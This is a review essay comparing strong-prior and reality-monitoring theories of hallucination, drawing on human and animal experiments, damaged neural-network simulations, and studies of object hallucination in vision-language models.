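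Smailes and colleagues checked how consistently such tasks measure people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. False alarms in noise scored 0.85 and 0.94, while errors about the source of a memory scored between 0.37 and 0.78. Poor reliability shrinks correlations and may well explain why small studies disagree, but it doesn't explain the weak correlation between memory errors and questionnaire scores in Moseley and colleagues' data. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what it would be with perfect measurement. With reliabilities of 0.68 for the memory errors and 0.87 for the questionnaire, the correlation rises from 0.02 to about 0.03. Even the top of its confidence interval rises only from 0.07 to 0.09.

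Moseley and colleagues think the false alarms support theories in which expectations influence perception too much. Smailes and colleagues, however, describe detecting speech in noise as a test of whether people mistake internal events for external ones, which is the monitoring hypothesis. Both descriptions fit, since a listener may hear a word in the noise because she expects speech or because she mistakes her own inner speech for an external voice.

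Scientific American describes a 2016 experiment that bears on the second possibility. Participants listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words. Hallucination-prone people were more likely to report a voice when they did this, whether or not there was one. This connects false alarms to inner speech, as monitor theory requires. However, silently saying a sentence can also make people expect to hear it.

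The large study does count against a single monitor that handles both memories and perceptions. Errors in the memory task had almost no correlation (0.02) with false alarms in noise, so how often someone misremembered an imagined word did not predict how often she would hear speech that wasn't there. There could still be a monitor that works only during perception, or a fault in memory for sources that only patients have. Garrison and colleagues found that patients did worse on a very similar task.

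### Learning to expect a tone

The best-known support for the strong-prior hypothesis comes from conditioned hallucinations. For example, someone who has learned that a light goes with a tone may hear the tone when only the light appears. The method is more than a century old, and its results vary widely. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes an early experiment in which tones never made people see the colours paired with them, and a later one in which 95% of participants had at least one conditioned hallucination. In a third experiment, participants were told that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately. They reported more false colours than people in a similar experiment without the threat. We don't know whether the threat changed what they saw or only what they were willing to report.

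The modern revival owes much to Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), who concluded in their title that *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. People who hallucinate had more conditioned false alarms, and Batkovskyte and colleagues say that later studies with the same method have consistently linked hallucination-proneness to heavier use of expectations learned during the task. But they also cite studies in which hallucination-prone people seemed to have a general expectation of hearing speech, yet were no more affected than others by expectations the experimenter created.

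Failed reality monitoring can also explain conditioned hallucinations. The light may bring back an ordinary memory of the tone, which the listener then mistakes for a sound. Training would then supply the internal signal, and the error would be in judging its source. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter would have to know whether the light made the brain's response to the tone unusually strong or whether the listener judged a response of ordinary strength to be real.

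Researchers can also test whether false alarms reflect an expectation. Weilnhammer, Murai and Whitney (2024), in *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, asked 22 healthy volunteers to detect faint, nearly vertical gratings in visual noise. By chance, some noise images contained more near-vertical structure than others. The volunteers made more false alarms on those images, so they weren't just pressing the button at random. They also made more when the previous trial had shown a strong grating.

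This shows that the false alarms were related to perception, but a low threshold would produce most of the same pattern. Noise that resembles a vertical grating will excite cells that respond to vertical gratings, and a monitor with a low threshold will let more of that excitation through.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that the volunteers drifted between two modes, each lasting about two minutes on average. In the "external" mode, their answers followed the image on the screen. In the "internal" mode, which took up 29% of the time, they depended more on what had come before, and false alarms were more common. The noise that set off a report also shifted towards the tilt of the grating the volunteer had just seen. This shift is what a prior with specific content should produce, because it favours noise that fits the content. It is harder to explain with a lower threshold, which should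 admit more noise of every tilt.

The volunteers were all healthy, so applying these results to clinical hallucinations is conjecture. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a hallucination may begin when noise happens to fit an expectation and last until the brain switches from the internal mode back to the external one. They also propose that people with psychosis spend more time than others in the external mode but have stronger expectations in the internal one. That would explain why researchers have found weak priors in some experiments on psychosis and strong priors in others, but nobody has yet tested the proposal in patients with this method.

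### Trusting one's own guess

Batkovskyte and colleagues tested whether the source of a prior matters. In their first experiment, hallucination-prone people were worse at telling degraded speech from scrambled sounds. In the second, 98 people heard a degraded word that they could identify only about 6% of the time. On some trials they typed a guess, and on others they read a word on the screen that had supposedly come from a speech-recognition program. They then heard a word five times, each time more clearly, and typed what they heard.

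The two kinds of hint, a written word and the participant's own guess, had to be equally good. A written word could easily be right half the time, but people's own guesses were nearly always wrong. Batkovskyte and colleagues therefore prepared degraded recordings of about 8,000 words in advance. On half of the guessing trials, the computer played whatever word the participant had typed, which made her guess correct.

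Participants stuck with their own wrong guesses longer than with wrong words on the screen. Hallucination-prone people did this more than others, and the written word helped them less when it was right. The differences were small. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire gave answers that were shifted towards their own wrong guess by about 0.04 on an index from −1 to 1.

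A general tendency to overweight priors would have increased the influence of both kinds of hint. Batkovskyte and colleagues conclude that hallucination-prone people assign too much precision to their own predictions and too little to those from other people. This version of misweighted precision is close to source monitoring, because the brain must somehow register which predictions are its own to weight them differently.

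This result could have more ordinary explanations. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have typed, and suspicious people may distrust a computer program. Delusion-proneness also predicted this reliance on one's own guesses, although it did not predict speech detection in the first experiment. The second experiment may therefore have measured stubbornness about beliefs as much as a disturbance of hearing.

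### Rats, mice and dopamine

Animals can't say what they perceive, but their behaviour sometimes reveals it. A rat that becomes ill after drinking sugar water will drink less of it for days. Peter Holland taught rats to expect sugar water after a tone, then made them ill after playing the tone alone. They later drank less sugar water, although they had never become ill after drinking it. Apparently, the tone had evoked a representation of the taste, which the rats came to associate with feeling sick.

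*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* uses the term "impaired reality testing" to describe an animal processing an absent taste as if it were present. Normal animals usually do this only early in training. After more pairings, the tone still predicts sugar, but the rats no longer treat the taste it evokes as real. In animals altered to model aspects of schizophrenia, the early stage seems to persist.

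If repeated pairing makes a prior more precise, the simplest form of the strong-prior hypothesis predicts that the absent taste will become more convincing with training. Instead, it becomes less convincing. A monitor that gradually learns to tell an evoked taste from a real one would explain this better, and a failure of that learning would explain the altered animals. But this argument depends on how similar the rat's evoked taste is to a hallucination, and a rat could avoid a drink that reminds it of illness even if it never seemed to taste the drink when no drink was there.

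Experiments on mice come closer to the tasks that people do. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) had mice report whether they heard a tone in noise, and measured each mouse's confidence by how long it then waited for its reward. False alarms rose when tones came more often and when the mice received ketamine, a drug that can cause psychotic symptoms in people. Stimulating dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from sensory areas, also raised false alarms. Buck and colleagues treat this last result as evidence that dopamine *causes* confident false percepts.

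Causal evidence is rare in this field, and it strengthens Cassidy and colleagues' finding that excess dopamine in patients was associated with a bias towards the tones they expected. Drugs that raise dopamine can also bring on psychotic symptoms, and drugs that block dopamine receptors in the striatum relieve them. Buck and colleagues think excess dopamine is probably enough to produce hallucinations but not necessary, since other chemical messengers, such as acetylcholine, also seem to play a part.

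The effect of signal frequency shows that expectations can produce false alarms in mice. Dopamine may work by strengthening those expectations, but it could also amplify the sensory signal or lower the level at which the mouse treats a signal as real. Buck and colleagues say that researchers are still working out what this dopamine pathway computes, so the experiment shows that more dopamine can cause hallucination-like behaviour but not which fault it produces.

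### Which faults reproduce the behaviour?

Buck and colleagues argue that researchers have tested rival theories with separate experiments for too long. With their simulated listener, they could compare several theories on the same task. The listener combines an expectation with the evidence by adding their log odds:

logit(percept) = logit(expectation) + logit(evidence),

where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the listener expects a signal with a probability of 70% and hears something that, on its own, would make a signal 40% likely. The odds are 7 to 3 and 2 to 3. Multiplying them gives 14 to 9, so the listener thinks there is a 61% chance of a signal and says "yes".

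After each trial, the listener learns whether there was a signal and moves its expectation by a fraction of the error. In the example, the error is −0.61 if there was no signal. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation falls from 70% to 64%, but with a rate of 0.01 it falls only to 69%. A listener that learns slowly therefore keeps its initial expectation for a long time, whether biased or neutral. This is why slow learning without an initial bias failed as a version of the strong prior.

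The simulated listener also learns how rewarding it is to say "yes". Buck and colleagues included this to test "aberrant salience", the theory that excess dopamine makes unimportant things seem significant. To pass their test, a change had to produce both effects in the table.

| Change to the listener | Reports more signals | More confident in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes |
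| Faster learning | No | Yes |
| Slower learning | No | No |
| Slower learning and an initial bias | Yes | Yes |
| Learns more from signals than from their absence | Yes | Yes |
| Learns more from reward than from its absence | No | Yes |
| Learns faster when signals are rewarded | Yes | Yes |

The initial bias could concern either the signals or the rewards. The simplest version of aberrant salience, in which the listener learns too much from rewards, failed, but a version that mixes rewards with signals passed. Several different faults therefore remain possible, and standard experiments cannot distinguish them. When Buck and colleagues simulated such an experiment and tried to infer the listener's settings from its answers, their estimates were poor. They propose varying the frequency of signals and the reward for saying "yes" independently. Confidence should then show opposite trends over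 a block of trials in a listener with an initial bias and in one that learns too much from signals.

The comparison included no version of failed reality monitoring, so it shows which kinds of strong prior are plausible, but not whether a strong prior explains the results better than a faulty monitor. The earlier listener whose criterion moved from 0.5 to −0.60 shows how one such monitor would have done. She reports more signals, which meets the first requirement. But her new false alarms rest on weak evidence, so the average evidence behind a false alarm falls from 1.14 to 0.46. If her confidence depends on the strength of the evidence, she should become less sure of her false alarms, and this monitor would fail the test.

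A monitor theorist would reply that the label "real" makes a signal convincing, however weak the signal is. A model built that way might pass the test, but the theorist would then have to explain how the label affects confidence. Phillips and Brown found that kind of detail missing from Lau's account.

### Does prefrontal damage do what a monitor theory predicts?

Lau places the monitor in the prefrontal cortex. On that account, destroying the monitor there should abolish hallucinations if signals need its approval, but cause them if it only blocks signals. Any hallucinations caused this way should involve sights as well as sounds, unless each sense has its own monitor.

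The evidence closest to this concerns the paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the front of the brain's inner surface that varies in shape from person to person. Garrison and colleagues report that its shape is related to how well healthy people do in tests of reality monitoring, and that patients with schizophrenia who have a shorter fold are more likely to hallucinate. The neighbouring prefrontal cortex is active when healthy people judge the source of a memory, and it works abnormally in patients who do this badly.

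These findings connect the same region to monitoring and to hallucinations, which questionnaires alone could not do. But a short fold is an anatomical difference, not an injury. It may accompany other differences in the brain, and researchers can't lengthen it to test whether the voices stop. Tests of memory also point to the midline of the prefrontal cortex, whereas Dijkstra's study of perception pointed to the anterior insula. The two regions may belong to one network, or people may have separate monitors for memory and perception. Separate monitors would fit the lack of any correlation between the two kinds of error in Moseley and colleagues' sample.

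Gershman discusses patients with prefrontal damage who can evidently still reject the idea that their relatives are impostors, which is a reason to be wary of simple predictions. However, this evidence concerns delusions, and it does not show how an injury to the anterior insula or the cortex around the paracingulate sulcus would affect imagined voices.

A problem in the sensory system can apparently be enough to cause hallucinations. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome see things that aren't there after losing their sight, with no known damage to a reality monitor. A strong-prior theorist would say that expectations dominate their perception because the eyes no longer supply reliable evidence, while a monitor theorist would say that spontaneous activity in the visual system has become strong enough to pass a normal threshold. Garrison and colleagues raise a similar possibility for voices.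 Auditory cortex sometimes becomes active in healthy people during silence, and if that activity were unusually vivid, a person might mistake it for a voice even with a normal monitor.

Visual hallucinations are also common in Parkinson's disease, affecting about 40% of patients. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Lars Muckli suggests testing whether people prone to visual hallucinations start to report absent patterns at a different level of imagery from other people. If they did so at a lower level, their threshold would be the more likely cause. If they had the same threshold but stronger imagery, the cause would be the signal. Vividness ratings alone could not establish this, because they mix imagery with perception in Dijkstra and Fleming's model, so researchers would also have to measure the strength of the signal in the visual system.

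## What happens when simulated networks are damaged?

In a simulated network, a researcher can damage only one part and see whether hallucination-like output follows. Since the late 1980s, several groups have cut connections, weakened inputs or changed precisions, and their networks then produced words, shapes or chirps that the input did not support. Most of this damage resembles misweighted precision, so the simulations show that faults like it can be enough to produce hallucination-like output. They don't test failed reality monitoring, because none of the networks had a separate reality monitor.

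### A pruned memory

The human brain removes many of its connections during adolescence, and schizophrenia often begins soon afterwards. In *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, Hoffman and Dobscha (1989) simulated what might happen if this pruning went too far.

They used a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every unit connects to every other. Theirs had 100 units in a square grid, each either on or off, and stored nine random patterns. The strength of a connection was the number of patterns in which its two units were in the same state minus the number in which they differed. When such a network starts from part of a stored pattern, each unit switches on or off according to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the whole pattern usually reappears.

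A connection survived the pruning only if its strength, ignoring the sign, exceeded its length times a pruning coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.6, a connection eight units long needed a strength above 4.8. Its two units therefore had to agree in at least seven of the nine patterns, or disagree in at least seven.

Hoffman and Dobscha pruned ten networks to different degrees and started each one from inaccurate copies of its memories. Recall stayed good until pruning had removed about 80% of the connections' total length. Beyond that, the networks often settled into patchworks of several memories, mostly when the starting copy was poor. In the three most heavily pruned networks, some patches of 12 or more units also kept returning to a pattern that was not part of any memory. Hoffman and Dobscha called these patches "parasitic foci" and compared them to hallucinations because the patterns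 appeared regardless of what the surrounding units were doing and did not come from anything the network had stored.

Neither theory of hallucination describes this fault well. The starting copy was the network's only input, so no further evidence arrived during a run for a strong prior to outweigh. The parasitic pattern was also an error of recall, not a learned expectation. Hoffman and Dobscha always gave the network a cue, whereas people can hallucinate a voice in silence.

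### A word in the pauses

Hoffman's next model came closer to perception. Hoffman and McGlashan (1997), in *Synaptic Elimination, Neurodevelopment, and the Mechanism of Hallucinated "Voices" in Schizophrenia*, built a network of 148 units that turned simplified speech sounds into words. It learned 30 words from 256 sentences. A storage layer acted as working memory by keeping a copy of the network's previous internal state, which let earlier words influence how it identified the next one. Shuffling the words of the test sentences disrupted this context, and the network recognised far fewer of them.

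They then pruned the weakest connections from the storage layer. With degraded sounds, the network's recognition rate rose from 67% to 91% when they had removed 64% of the connections. Its performance fell with further pruning, and when between 80% and 95% of the connections were gone, it began to produce a word during the silent pauses between sentences.

The hallucinated word was always "won't". At the lower levels of pruning it appeared only after sentences ending in "woman", "man" or "God", and it followed only words that it had followed in training. Hoffman and McGlashan concluded that the network's expectation was normal but exaggerated. This is a perceptual machine hallucination, and a strong prior seems to have caused it, because the network's memory of the last word outweighed the silence.

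As a control, Hoffman and McGlashan also removed whole units from the storage layer or from the layer it feeds. They removed the most active units, the least active ones or a random selection, and none of these lesions caused hallucinations. So severe damage alone does not explain the "won't" that the network produced during silence.

The study lacked a control for the rival theory. A separate algorithm compared the network's pattern of output activity with the codes for the 30 words. If no word was clearly the best match, the algorithm recorded that the network had perceived nothing. This rule works a little like a reality threshold, though it depends on how clear a pattern is, not where it came from. Hoffman and McGlashan could have relaxed the rule in an undamaged network and counted the words that appeared in the pauses. Pruning was enough to cause false words, but without that comparison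 we don't know whether a more lenient rule would have been enough too.

### Weak inputs and strong connections

Hoffman and Dobscha's networks had worse memory after pruning, but many patients who hallucinate have fairly normal memories. Horn and Ruppin (1995), in *Compensatory Mechanisms in an Attractor Neural Network Model of Schizophrenia*, found a way to keep memory intact. They started from the psychiatrist J. R. Stevens's hypothesis that neurons in the temporal lobe degenerate and that the frontal areas that used to receive their signals grow new connections to compensate.

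Horn and Ruppin's network was also a memory of the Hopfield type, but it received a continuing input from outside. Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019), in *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, set out its equations. With the changes included, the total input to unit i is

h_i = c Σ_j W_ij S_j + e ξ_i,

where S_j is the activity of unit j, W_ij the original strength of its connection to unit i, and ξ_i the input from outside. The unit is active with probability 1/(1 + exp[−(h_i − θ)/T]), where θ is its threshold and T the level of noise. In a healthy network, c and e are both 1.

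Horn and Ruppin lowered e to represent the lost input, then raised c and T to represent the compensation. The network could still recall its memories when given a cue, but it also recalled them without one. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0.5, a noise level of 0.1, and an input of 0.3 from stray activity elsewhere in the network. It is active 12% of the time. Raising c to 1.5 increases the stray input to 0.45, and the unit is active 38% of the time. If all the units of one memory support each other in this way, the whole memory can appear without a cue.

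In a companion paper, *A Neural Model of Delusions and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia*, Ruppin, Reggia and Horn report that this spontaneous recall favours some memories over others. They compare this to patients' hallucinations and delusions, which tend to return to a few themes. Lanillos and colleagues describe an extra learning rule that makes the effect stronger. It strengthens connections between units that were recently active together, so each spontaneous recall makes the next more likely. Horn and Ruppin included the rule to represent raised dopamine.

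Lowering e and raising c resembles misweighted precision in form, since the first reduces the influence of outside input and the second increases that of stored knowledge. But the network only recalls memories, and healthy people often do that without a cue and without hallucinating. For a recalled sentence to become a hallucinated voice, something must also make it seem present, and the model leaves out that step. A monitor theorist could accept the simulation as an account of where the internal signal comes from, then add a failed monitor to explain why the person takes it for real.

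### Losing sight

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, modelled perception with a deep Boltzmann machine to explain the visions that can follow a loss of sight. This is a network of several layers that learns to generate images like those it was trained on. Signals pass both up and down between neighbouring layers. Reichert and colleagues trained one version on squares and triangles and another on handwritten digits, using 60,000 images for each.

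Each unit switches on at random, with a probability that depends on its input and on a bias, which is its built-in readiness to fire. To simulate blindness, the researchers gave the network a permanently blank image. They then let every unit adjust its bias according to

change in bias = η × (usual activity − current activity),

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. Real neurons do something similar when they lose their input and become more excitable over hours or days.

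Suppose a unit has a bias of −3 and usually receives an input of 2. The sum is −1, so the unit is on 27% of the time. When its input disappears, it is on only 5% of the time. The rule then raises its bias. Once the bias reaches −1, the unit is again on 27% of the time, with no input. In the full network, the units excite each other, so as they become more excitable, they can together sustain a complete shape.

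This adjustment was useful when the damage was mild. After Reichert and colleagues turned 65% of the pixels in each image black, the network at first failed to represent the shapes and digits properly, but it recovered almost completely as the biases changed. With a blank image, the same process led to hallucinations. They began after a period of inactivity, just as some patients start hallucinating only some time after a sudden loss of sight. Well-formed shapes or digits then appeared abruptly in the network's upper layers. When only the top half of the image was blank, the false shapes stayed in that half.

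This may not be *mis*weighted precision. *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a 2026 review of research on the syndrome, points out that losing sight makes visual signals less reliable, so a brain would be right to rely on them less, as with the noisy headphones.

Another experiment by Reichert and colleagues gives a clearer answer. They showed the network one undamaged image throughout, so the input was perfectly reliable but never varied. At first the network represented that image. Then the units that coded for it became less excitable, the idle units became more excitable, and the upper layers eventually represented shapes or digits other than the one shown. When the researchers modestly increased the influence of signals travelling upwards, the network represented the true image again. The evidence had been reaching the network all along but was misweighted, so it had too little influence.

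A failed monitor could not explain this result, because the content of the representation had changed, not just its label. Reichert and colleagues saw this by using a copy of the network to turn its internal states back into pictures. The copy was only for measurement, and the network itself had no component that judged whether its pictures were real.

Reichert and colleagues also tested which layers were necessary for hallucinations. A network trained without its top layer could not generate whole objects, so it could not hallucinate them. When they permanently silenced the first hidden layer and let the rest of the network adapt, hallucinations still developed. But when they briefly silenced that layer in a network that was already hallucinating, the hallucinations stopped. Similarly, a patient's hallucinations had paused while magnetic pulses suppressed early visual areas. A layer can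 therefore be necessary for an ongoing hallucination even though hallucinations can develop without it, and a single lesion would show only one of these facts.

The model also links the hallucinations to drowsiness, which often triggers them in patients. Reichert and colleagues assumed that drowsiness lowers acetylcholine, and that less acetylcholine gives more influence to signals from higher layers. When acetylcholine was low, hallucinations began after a smaller change in the biases. For a time they occurred only when it was low, so a person at that stage would hallucinate when drowsy but not when alert.

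### A missing chirp

*The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated bird that listens to a song and predicts it with a two-level generative model, in which precision is an explicit number. A slow process at the upper level controls a faster one below, which produces the pitch and loudness of each chirp. The researchers played the song without its last three chirps and looked at what the model perceived.

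The undamaged model briefly perceived the first missing chirp, at the right time but at too low a pitch, and a burst of prediction error followed. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* shows the same effect in a later birdsong simulation. In these models, a false percept of an omitted note comes from normal prediction and is not evidence of damage, and the prediction error normally ends it.

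Adams and colleagues then changed the precisions in two steps. They give the values as natural logarithms, so lowering a value by 1 divides the precision by about 2.7.

| Condition | Upper level | Lower level | Senses | What the model perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 16 | 8 | 2 | The song, then one brief false chirp |
| Weaker upper level | 2 | 8 | 2 | The song with its third chirp missing |
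| Weaker upper level and senses | 2 | 8 | −2 | A false song that continues after the real one stops |

The first change made the model's expectations about the order of the chirps much less precise. The model missed a chirp that was present and reacted less to the omission, because nearly every sound was now slightly unexpected. The second change divided sensory precision by about 55. The model then kept roughly the right tempo but no longer tracked the pitch, and it kept inferring sounds during the silence.

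This looks like the underweighted evidence in the earlier example with silent headphones, but here the two levels of the model changed in opposite directions relative to the senses. The gap between the upper level and the senses is 14 in the undamaged model and only 4 in the hallucinating one, so the highest prior is weaker relative to the senses during the hallucination than in health. The gap between the lower level and the senses grew from 6 to 10, so the prior is too strong only at the lower level. Apparently that level ran on its own, with too little guidance from the upper level and too little correction from the senses.

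Adams and colleagues lowered sensory precision to compensate for the first change, so their simulation does not show what lowering it alone would have done.

In another simulation from the same paper, according to Lanillos and colleagues, Adams's group stopped the model from lowering the precision of sensations it caused itself and made the prior more precise to compensate. The model then had difficulty telling its own touch from someone else's. Reality monitoring is supposed to prevent such errors about source, but the researchers produced this one by changing precisions. Mistaking one's own actions for another person's therefore doesn't by itself show that a separate monitor has failed.

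### A conversation in silence

In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018) suggested that the prior for a voice could come from a person's expectations about a conversation, since many people who hear voices talk with them. Their simulated listener alternates between speaking and listening. At each moment it must infer whether it is speaking and whether there is a voice to hear. It must also infer which of several possible plans it is following, such as taking turns or listening throughout.

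The parameter ζ sets how much the simulated listener relies on sound as evidence of a voice. In one simulation, the listener identified every silence correctly when ζ was 0.7. At 0.525 its inferences about two of the silences were uncertain, and at 0.3 it inferred a voice in both with high confidence. It had inferred that its plan was to listen to someone at those moments, and the silence carried too little weight to correct that inference.

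Low reliance on sound was necessary but not sufficient for hallucinations in this model. With one set of six plans, the listener did not hallucinate even when ζ was 0.3. Benrimoh and colleagues then deleted the plan it had been using. The listener's own movements indicated that it was speaking at the second step and had stopped by the third. Only two of the remaining plans fitted this, and both included a voice at the third step. The listener heard that voice when ζ was 0.3 but not when it was 0.7. Making the listener more confident in its plans had a similar effect, adding a hallucination when ζ was 0.525 but not when it was 0.7.

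The two faults may begin at different times. *Hallucinations both in and out of context*, a related paper from 2019, suggests that a person could have an abnormal model of the world for years without hallucinating, until something lowered the precision of the senses. A strongly held belief might cause this loss of precision, because someone whose senses keep contradicting the belief may come to trust those senses less.

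Benrimoh and colleagues' simulated listener is relevant to monitor theory because it must infer whether it is speaking from signals about its own movements. The researchers kept these signals perfectly reliable throughout. Making them unreliable while leaving hearing and plans intact would have been a reasonable test of whether misjudging the source of speech can produce a voice. Even that test would have been limited, because the model does not represent a voice's content separately from whether the voice is real. It has a single state for whether a voice is present, and the hallucination is an error in that state.

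### Losing track of echoes

Circular inference comes closer to damaging a mechanism that tracks sources. Jardri and Denève simulated it in 2013. Lanillos and colleagues describe a network in which low levels deal with sensations and high levels with expectations. Each unit sends its neighbour its current belief minus what that neighbour has just sent to it, so the neighbour doesn't get its own message back. The subtraction is scaled by a number, α, which ranges from 1 in a healthy network to 0 when inhibition has failed completely and units count their own evidence again.

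The subtraction in effect records where information came from. When Jardri and Denève damaged it without changing the strength of any connection, the network became too confident in false conclusions. But when they damaged the upward and downward loops equally, the network still reached sensible conclusions, so the imbalance between the loops mattered more than the damage.

This subtraction does part of a reality monitor's job, because it prevents the network from treating an expectation as a sensation. But it is spread over every connection in the network and changes the signals themselves, rather than giving each representation a label that could be wrong while the representation stayed the same. The simulation supports the idea that losing track of sources can cause false percepts, but not the idea that a separate mechanism for judging what is real has failed.

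### Where is the monitor?

| Model | Damaged part | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Dobscha | Long, weak connections in a memory network | Intruding patterns that match no memory | Runs without a cue |
| Hoffman and McGlashan | Connections from working memory | "Won't" during pauses | A more lenient rule for reporting words |
| Horn and Ruppin | Outside input, with stronger internal connections | Recall without a cue | A way to tell recall from perception |
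| Reichert and colleagues | Visual input, with more excitable units | Shapes and digits that are not in the image | A monitor that could accept or reject them |
| Adams and colleagues | Upper-level and sensory precision | A song that continues in silence | Lower sensory precision alone |
| Benrimoh and colleagues | Reliance on sound, and available plans | A voice during silence | Unreliable signals about one's own speech |
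| Jardri and Denève | Inhibition that cancels echoes | Overconfidence in false conclusions | A separate label for what is real |

In all seven models, the researchers decided what counted as a hallucination by comparing the network's state with an input they controlled. The networks could not make that comparison themselves.

The wider literature up to 2019 looks similar. Lanillos and colleagues' table of schizophrenia models has nine entries. The alterations include overloaded memories, pruned connections, noise between levels and abnormal precision, but none damages a separate monitor of reality. One entry shows how researchers could compare rival faults properly. Hoffman's group trained a network called DISCERN to retell stories, damaged it in eight ways, and measured how well each version reproduced patients' mistakes. Pruning working memory and learning too much from errors gave the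 best fits. The mistakes, such as swapping one character for another, were closer to delusions than to hallucinations, but the same method would work for comparing a strong prior with a lax monitor in a network that had both.

*Modeling the Hallucinating Brain* (Zareh, Manshaei and Zahabi, 2021) does include a monitor. The paper follows Gershman's suggestion that his adversarial theory might extend to hallucinations. The visual and parietal areas act as the generator and produce imagined images, while the prefrontal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus act as the discriminator and classify images as imagined or real. When a disturbance in dopamine or another chemical messenger impairs the discriminator, it classifies imagined images as real.

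However, Zareh and colleagues did not train or damage a network. Their paper matches parts of the brain to parts of a generative adversarial network and leaves testing the model to future work. They also assume that the generator and discriminator fail together, with the visual areas processing poor data while the frontal areas misjudge it. Simulating their proposal would therefore not show whether a faulty discriminator alone is enough to cause hallucinations. Zareh and colleagues also describe the contest between generator and discriminator as something the disorder sets off, whereas in Gershman's theory it is how a healthy brain learns.

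Adding a monitor to one of the other networks would be a start, but the result would depend on which cue the monitor used. In Reichert and colleagues' blind network, the biases change until average activity returns to its level during normal sight. A healthy monitor that relied only on signal strength, with its threshold set before the blindness, would probably accept the false shapes as real. When acetylcholine rose and fell, activity was about twice as high during the hallucinations as at other times, which would make such a monitor even more likely to accept them. Yet people with Charles Bonnet syndrome generally come to realize that their hallucinations aren't real. Reichert and colleagues attribute this to healthy reasoning in areas outside the visual system, which their model does not include.

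## Do vision-language models trust their expectations over the image?

When a vision-language model describes an object that is not in the picture, researchers call the error object hallucination. They often blame the language prior: forks and plates appear together so often in text that a model reports a fork when the picture shows only a plate. Of the systems in everyday use, vision-language models come closest to what the strong-prior theory describes.

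### Where the image meets the text

*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes a common three-part design for vision-language models. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A small network called a connector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the image tokens along with the question and produces an answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

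Inside the language model, components called attention heads move information between positions. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the image tokens, the question and the answer so far, and mixes their contents in those proportions. The weight on visual evidence could be the share of attention that goes to the image, the strength of the signal the image tokens carry, or how much the picture changes the probabilities of the next word.

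None of these is precision in the sense of Bogacz's network, where the weight scales a prediction error, because a standard vision-language model computes no such error as it answers. Attention is an especially loose stand-in for precision. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel found in *What's in the Image?* (2024) that the question's tokens store information about the whole image, so a head that attends only to words may still pick up information about the image. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that attention to the image correlates with hallucination in some heads and with accuracy in others, and that the direction can change between benchmarks. *CounterCount* (2026) notes that models can also miscount objects while attending to them.

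Output probabilities fit the theory better, because the log odds of a prior and of the evidence simply add up.

### Estimating the weight from answers

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used this to estimate the weights. They gave four small open models a question, a passage and a picture that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the picture showed a blue one. They also measured each model's preference with only the passage, only the picture, and neither. From these they predicted its preference when it had both:

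log odds of the passage's answer = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

Here π₀ is the prior, the preference from the question alone. e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the picture, and β_T and β_V are their weights. In a well-calibrated observer both weights would be 1.

Barua and colleagues blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages at random. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then tested them on new examples. The formula explained between 69% and 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. Fixing both weights at 1 made the predictions clearly worse, so in this sense the models misweight evidence.

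Vision-language models do not always give text too much weight, however. On questions about real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave the passage only 0.675 times the weight it gave the picture. But the passage supplied 2.88 times as much evidence because it stated the answer outright, so the text contributed 1.94 times as much as the picture (0.675 × 2.88). Counting answers alone would therefore make the model look biased towards text, although it was biased towards the picture.

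The passage is evidence, though, and the strong-prior theory is about π₀. In three of the models the prior counted for about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and in Qwen3.5-4B it counted for only 53% to 66% as much. An inflated prior would have counted for more than the rule requires. But a prior of normal weight can still override the picture too often if the model gives the picture too little weight, and Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior independently of the evidence.

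*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared six models with an ideal observer. When one cue became less reliable, the models shifted towards the other, but only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer would have. They also gave a coarse image no weight, where the ideal observer would have given it a small one. Rewording the prompt changed the weights, so they are not fixed properties of a model in the way a person's precision settings are supposed to be.

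### Five-legged dogs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created a sharper conflict between stored knowledge and the picture in their benchmark, *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered pictures of familiar things, giving dogs a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched common knowledge instead of the picture. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

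Some of the pictures lacked something, such as a piece on a chessboard. Giving the familiar count for these pictures is a hallucination, unlike overlooking a leg, because the count includes an absent object. Vo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed objects from their usual scenes, and models often said the objects were still there.

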